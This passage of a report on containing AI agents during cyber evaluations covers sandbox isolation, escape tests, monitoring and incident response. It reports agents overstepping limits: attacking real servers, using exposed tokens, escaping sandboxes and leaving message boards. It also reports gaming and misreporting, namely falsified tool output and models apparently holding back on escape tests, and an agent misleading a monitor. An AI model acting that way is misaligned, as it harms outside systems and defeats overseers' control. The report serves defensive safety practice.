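Even for weights, the limit has to cover all the routes out combined. For one terabyte to take a year to send out, total outbound traffic must stay below about 250,000 bits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. If 1,000 sandboxes each had that allowance, together they could send the terabyte in about nine hours. A thief could also shorten the time by compressing the weights.

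In 2025, Anthropic described its controls as preliminary and somewhat experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights before being detected would be very difficult. The work had already forced the company to learn how data left its internal systems, which improved its detection of attacks. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

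### What isolation costs

The most serious drawback of restricting network access is probably lost realism. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that a test without internet access may not represent the real risk, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular says that controlled access is sometimes critical for the same reason. If a sealed test underestimates a model's ability, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

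An open connection, however, can inflate a score, because an agent may find the answer online without having the skill the test was supposed to measure. For a self-contained puzzle, closing the network can improve both safety and accuracy. The two conflict most in tests of long attacks, where searching for tools is part of the skill.

Isolation can also make tasks unsolvable. The spreadsheet task that led an OpenAI agent to attack the package server in May depended on Google Drive files the agent could not download. The agent that left a note on that server asking for a missing file needed a protein database it could not reach. In both cases, closing the network removed the intended solution and gave the agent a reason to look for another.

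Opening the network might not have helped. A later agent that needed the same protein file had internet access through WebCache and still couldn't find it, so it searched Hugging Face with a user's exposed token. It is better to supply the missing files and confirm that the task can be solved under the agent's network rules. Anthropic and UK AISI have both adopted such checks.

Restrictions can also reveal that the agent is in a test. In Hawk's most tightly controlled form of open access, a scan shows every port on every outside machine as open, and a lookup returns an invented address whether or not the site exists. A capable hacking agent might notice this, and the scan results are useless to it even if it doesn't. When the network is closed, Anthropic now recommends giving the agent an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than telling it that it has no internet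 access. The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

Restricting network access also takes work. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so in Hawk a Java program or a remote login may fail to reach a site that the tester has permitted. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to find and fix such problems. Rebuilding containment after a failure can take much longer. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, and some were still paused at the end of August.

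### When open access is justified

UK AISI gave its cyber ranges internet access to make them more realistic and to let agents download tools. Outside experts disagreed about the decision. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but saying that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also identified missing monitoring as the common failure in the 2026 incidents. The software developer Simon Willison was more critical. He was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing at all and, given that their cyber classifiers were also off, was not surprised that they attacked real targets (Willison, 2026).

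UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access in its cyber ranges, where it was previously the default. The institute is also building fine-grained network controls into the ranges to preserve as much realism as possible.

The original reasons for giving agents internet access justify less access than they received. Downloading a tool requires an agent to read from the internet, but most of the harmful actions required sending data, such as a message to a maintainer or a proposed code change. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one problematic run, registered accounts with outside providers of domain names and network tunnels, which also requires sending data. A proxy that allowed only downloads would have blocked most of these actions while keeping the tools available.

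Matching a human attacker is harder, because real attackers send messages and open accounts. UK AISI could build imitations of the sites attackers use, with simulated maintainers for the agent to deceive, but these would be expensive and less convincing than the real sites. If a test needs live access, the tester should have to explain what the agent must send, to whom, and why an imitation would not be enough.

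## How is containment checked, and who answers for it?

A tester can plan the right restrictions but fail to implement them. Anthropic thought that Irregular's environments had no internet connection, but they did, and the first break-in through it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has since admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it also needed a way to verify that a sandbox was sealed.

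In a hypothetical evaluation much like Irregular's, a laboratory hires an outside firm to test an unreleased model on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with 50 attempts at each, for a total of 2,000 runs. The targets are fictional companies, the filters are off, and a run can last 30 hours. Nothing in the environment is valuable, but the agent is highly capable, so the evaluation belongs in tier 3 and the agent should have no route to the internet.

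### Before the first run

The simplest check is to try to get out. A script on every machine in the environment tries to contact a server that the firm controls on the internet, first by name and then by numerical address. It tries again through each proxy and shared service within reach. If the server's log shows a visit, the environment is open. The script has to run on the target machines as well as in the agent's container, because in one of Irregular's tasks the agent could route its traffic through the targets.

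The firm should also open a connection on purpose once, to confirm that the script detects it. A script with a typo in the server's address would pass every environment, including an open one.

Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, not just when they first build the environment. OpenAI explains that one check is not enough because security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from somebody who did not realise that a change affected security. It is building automated tests, some run by its own models, to check regularly that the controls still work.

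A script tests only the routes its author thought of. A review of the configuration can find others, such as a shared folder, a forgotten credential or a permitted service with its own internet connection.

Anthropic then asks partners to have the model under test check its own containment. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and ideally the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox matters because the model might not follow the instruction to stop. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview went well beyond its instructions after it escaped.

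The firm also has to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents tend to look for a workaround when a task is blocked. The best evidence is a script that can carry out a known solution under the agent's own permissions and network rules. The script should run again after 30 hours, because one of Anthropic's incidents began when a target machine shut down on schedule during a run.

Before the incident, ExploitGym's creators had said that a fraction of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI looked into the claim afterward. A task that no model has solved may just be hard, but it is worth checking before hundreds of agents spend days on it. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it difficult to guarantee that every training problem is solvable. The same is probably true of a large evaluation, so the agent also needs a working way to give up.

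The table gives a judgement of how these checks would have fared against the failures of 2026.

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing outgoing connections | Anthropic's open connection | OpenAI's route, which depended on unknown flaws |
| Reviewing the configuration | The credential that OpenAI's sandboxes shared | The flaws themselves |
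| Having the model try to escape | Some of those flaws | UK AISI's incident, in which no agent needed to escape |
| Solving each task | The OpenAI task whose files were out of reach | A target that fails only late in a run, unless the check lasts as long |

### What a failed escape attempt proves

Suppose the model makes n independent attempts to escape and all of them fail. The highest success rate r that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

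(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 50 failures the true rate could still be 5.8%, and after 300 it could be 1%. If every agent in the 2,000 runs tried to escape, a 1% rate would mean about 20 escapes. Most agents won't try, so the real number should be much lower, but the check doesn't reveal how much lower.

The result also applies only to that model at that level of effort. On SandboxEscapeBench, success rose with the number of tokens a model could use, so a two-hour attempt is weak evidence about a 30-hour run. Evaluators may not have time for longer attempts. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole evaluation, and one 30-hour attempt would take roughly half of that. Running many attempts at once increases the sample size but does not make any attempt longer. The firm could sensibly run the long attempts weeks earlier with an older model and then repeat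 a shorter version with the new one, but the long result would apply to the older model.

A model may also fail to escape because it holds back, as GPT-5.2 often seemed to on SandboxEscapeBench. To check whether a model is holding back or unable to escape, the firm can plant a known flaw in a copy of the environment. If the model declines to use that flaw, its failure to escape the real environment is very weak evidence that the containment works.

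OpenAI found that a single agent may fail where a thousand agents that share notes would succeed.

A successful escape is much easier to interpret, because a single one shows that the barrier is inadequate. The firm then fixes the flaw and restarts its count from zero.

In Anthropic's review of its own recent evaluations, automated monitors searched the transcripts and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandbox tooling to reach external resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This suggests that the sandbox holds, at least against those models, but that configuration errors are common even at a company that is looking for them.

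### How to state the scope

At the start of a run, the prompt should list the targets the agent may attack, the actions it may take and the parts of the network that are off limits. Anthropic asks partners to write these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

The two sentences seem interchangeable when the network is closed, but they have very different effects when somebody has left it open. An agent that has read the claim and then reaches a real website can decide either that the tester was wrong or that the website is part of the simulation and therefore a fair target. Anthropic's models mostly found ways to keep believing the latter. The claim is also not an instruction, so an agent that uses the connection has not broken any rule.

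An agent that has read the instruction to leave the website alone doesn't need to work out whether the site is real or simulated, because the instruction applies either way. The instruction also gives a monitor a definite rule to enforce.

For the firm's evaluation, the prompt might read: "Attack only the three machines listed below. Do not contact any other machine, and do not access the internet. If the targets stop responding, end the task and say so." The last sentence matters because, in Anthropic's replays, permission to end a broken task worked better than most warnings.

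This kind of instruction suggests that internet access might be possible, and a determined agent may try to get it. That risk is a good reason to seal the network as well, but it hardly justifies going back to claims that may be false. Some models will also disobey the instruction, as Mythos 5 showed in simulated tasks with a clear scope.

### Monitoring that can stop a run

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which only produces a record for later, from blocking interventions, which can stop an action. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says its security work earlier in the year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

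Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must run a similar monitor on the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must give that monitor the scope of the exercise.

Without the scope, a monitor can't do much in a cyber test, where nearly everything the agent does is an attack. A calculation shows how accurate it has to be. Suppose each run has 1,500 actions and the monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly ends a run is

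1 − (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰

With an error rate of one in 1,000 actions, the monitor would wrongly end 78% of the runs. To keep that below 5%, it could make no more than about one error in 29,000 actions.

Few monitors that judge whether an action looks malicious will be that accurate. A simple rule against contacting outside addresses can be, because an agent in a sealed environment has no legitimate reason to contact one. The firm can let that rule end a run automatically and send less certain judgements to a person. It should probably also run one monitor that doesn't see the model's reasoning, since Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated misled a monitor that could see it.

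If training penalises an agent whenever a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid creating that incentive, though it doesn't explain how.

### Who receives the alarm, and how fast

An alarm is of little use without a rule for how to respond. In June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the run continue. People also get used to alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long.

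OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have settled the argument in June, since the responders already knew that the alert was genuine. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers.

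Putting these targets next to UK AISI's response in July takes some care, because they measure different intervals:

| Interval | UK AISI, July 2026 | OpenAI's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the first harmful action to an alert | About three days | None published |
| From the alert to staff looking at it | Minutes | 30 minutes |
| From then to a decision to pause | Part of the hour below | 30 minutes |
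| From the alert to full containment | Within an hour | None published |

If both of OpenAI's steps took their full time, an agent could have an hour before anybody had to pause it. UK AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines in that time. But OpenAI's figures are goals for every alert at any time of day, while UK AISI's figure comes from a single response on a weekday morning.

The first row matters most. UK AISI took an hour to respond to the alert, but nobody had been watching for the three days before it, so a faster response would have made little difference. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, about behaviour it already understands, and a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to notice.

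PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Only an automatic block is fast enough for actions like that.

### Practising the shutdown

Stopping an evaluation completely can be hard, as OpenAI found. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved. On 29 July it found another version of the model still in use. It is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test.

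The responders also had to remove what the agents had made, because stopping the model would have left it all in place. In the first hours of 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts, shut down six groups of containers that the agents had started, and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards.

The firm can rehearse this before the evaluation by starting a harmless run that deliberately breaks the scope, preferably at three in the morning to check that the named person can be reached at night. It then measures how long it takes for that person to respond and for traffic to stop leaving the environment.

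Responders should cut the network connection first and preserve the disks. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face using credentials it found in preserved files, which a hasty clean-up might have destroyed.

### After the last run

The firm now has 2,000 transcripts and a set of network logs. A random 10% sample of the transcripts would miss a single bad run nine times out of ten, so sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's wider search after the summer shows how to check every transcript without reviewing each one closely. Anthropic says a first scan went through about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

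That method depends on the transcripts being complete and honest. Anthropic's earlier search missed a set of transcripts, and METR found falsified tool output in some of OpenAI's transcripts. Network logs from outside the sandbox are harder for an agent to alter, and in a sealed environment any outside address in them is a finding. UK AISI's published infrastructure adds another independent record. According to the institute's announcement of its Engineering Playbook, a layer between its researchers and the model providers lets it audit calls to the models.

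Logs can also show early signs of a problem. OpenAI later found that an agent had first written a file to its package server on 20 April, three weeks before another agent left the first note there. One file would not have justified an emergency response, but it showed that a service meant for downloads also accepted uploads.

The firm should then replace every credential the agent could have reached, even if it finds no evidence of misuse, and delete any shared storage. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache. Nobody had cleaned up after the earlier agents' break-in, so the later group was able to benefit from it.

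If something gets out, there is also work to do outside the test environment. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI says it is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Approval for this evaluation should not automatically carry over to the next one. A new model invalidates the results of earlier escape attempts, and so does a larger token budget, because it gives agents more chances to look around. A new supporting service may add a way out. After any of these changes, the firm should rate the environment again and repeat the checks.

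### Laboratory, evaluator and vendor

The laboratory decides which model to hand over and whether to switch off the filters, so it creates most of the risk. It can also usually stop the test. If the model runs on the laboratory's own servers, cutting off the firm's access ends every run, wherever the sandbox is. The laboratory therefore can't reasonably leave all the monitoring to the firm.

Anthropic's practices for partners apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, but not to customers who use models with the safeguards on. Companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5 are being prepared. The published practices leave the checks to the partners and do not say who confirms that a partner has done them. In July, each company could believe the other had closed the network, and a written commitment alone would not rule out the same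 misunderstanding.

The evaluator builds the environment and is best placed to test it. One person at the firm should sign and date a statement that the connection tests passed, and send the laboratory the log. UK AISI has something similar, a sandboxing toolkit designed to support case-by-case decisions between "senior responsible owners and technical leads". This arrangement makes it clear whom to ask, but it did not prevent the July incident, because the decision to allow internet access was not reopened in time. An approval with an expiry date would have forced somebody to reopen it.

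A vendor is responsible for fixing flaws in its product once somebody reports them. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, and JFrog later worked with OpenAI to reproduce the problems and test the fixes. That was the right thing to do, but it did not protect OpenAI, whose agents found another way through within two days. JFrog presumably never promised that its package server would contain hundreds of capable hackers, and it was OpenAI that chose to rely on it for that.

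It can also be unclear which team inside a laboratory is responsible. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but in July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know what it was. OpenAI is writing a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the changes.

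How a company describes the cause of an incident also affects who appears responsible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. Attributing an incident to misconfiguration rather than a misaligned model shifts most of the responsibility from the laboratory to its partner, so it matters that someone outside the laboratory examines the evidence.

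### An outside look at Anthropic's monitoring

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

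This finding is worrying for anyone who hopes monitoring will make up for weaker isolation. If safety depends mostly on what models can't yet do, it declines with each new model unless safeguards improve at least as fast as the models do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This makes the criticism more credible, though readers cannot know whether a harsher review would also have been published intact. METR expects different terms for future work.

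### What governments ask for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

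The accord's wording covers break-outs. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes each company's promise to ensure "that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise applies during training and deployment, but the quoted text doesn't mention evaluations separately. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check its controls, an independent outsider assess them, and a board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

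The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An auditor hired before those standards exist will have little to audit against at first. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so six auditors could each use a different one.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, in support of an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, so outside evaluators couldn't read or follow it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump that day to publish it.

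State laws in California, Illinois and New York require developers to report some incidents. Covino and colleagues say these laws require little more than a summary, even for incidents serious enough to count. They recommend standard incident reports for internal models, with set contents, recipients and deadlines. They also want the voluntary federal framework to apply from the moment a company starts using a model internally, not only before a planned release. This would matter a great deal for test environments, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

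The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to state which attackers their security should withstand. Many of the measures protect unreleased model weights, and the Code treats a model that copies itself out as an insider threat. These measures help protect a laboratory's own assets, but they do much less to protect outsiders whose systems an agent can reach from a test environment that contains no weights.

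None of these published requirements sets a level of containment for tests. A company could meet all of them and still run a highly capable agent in an ordinary container if its own controls allowed it and its auditor did not object.

Congress could at least find out how often containment fails. Covino and colleagues suggest asking every developer how many times in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone. A company that reviews only a sample of its transcripts could not answer the first question.
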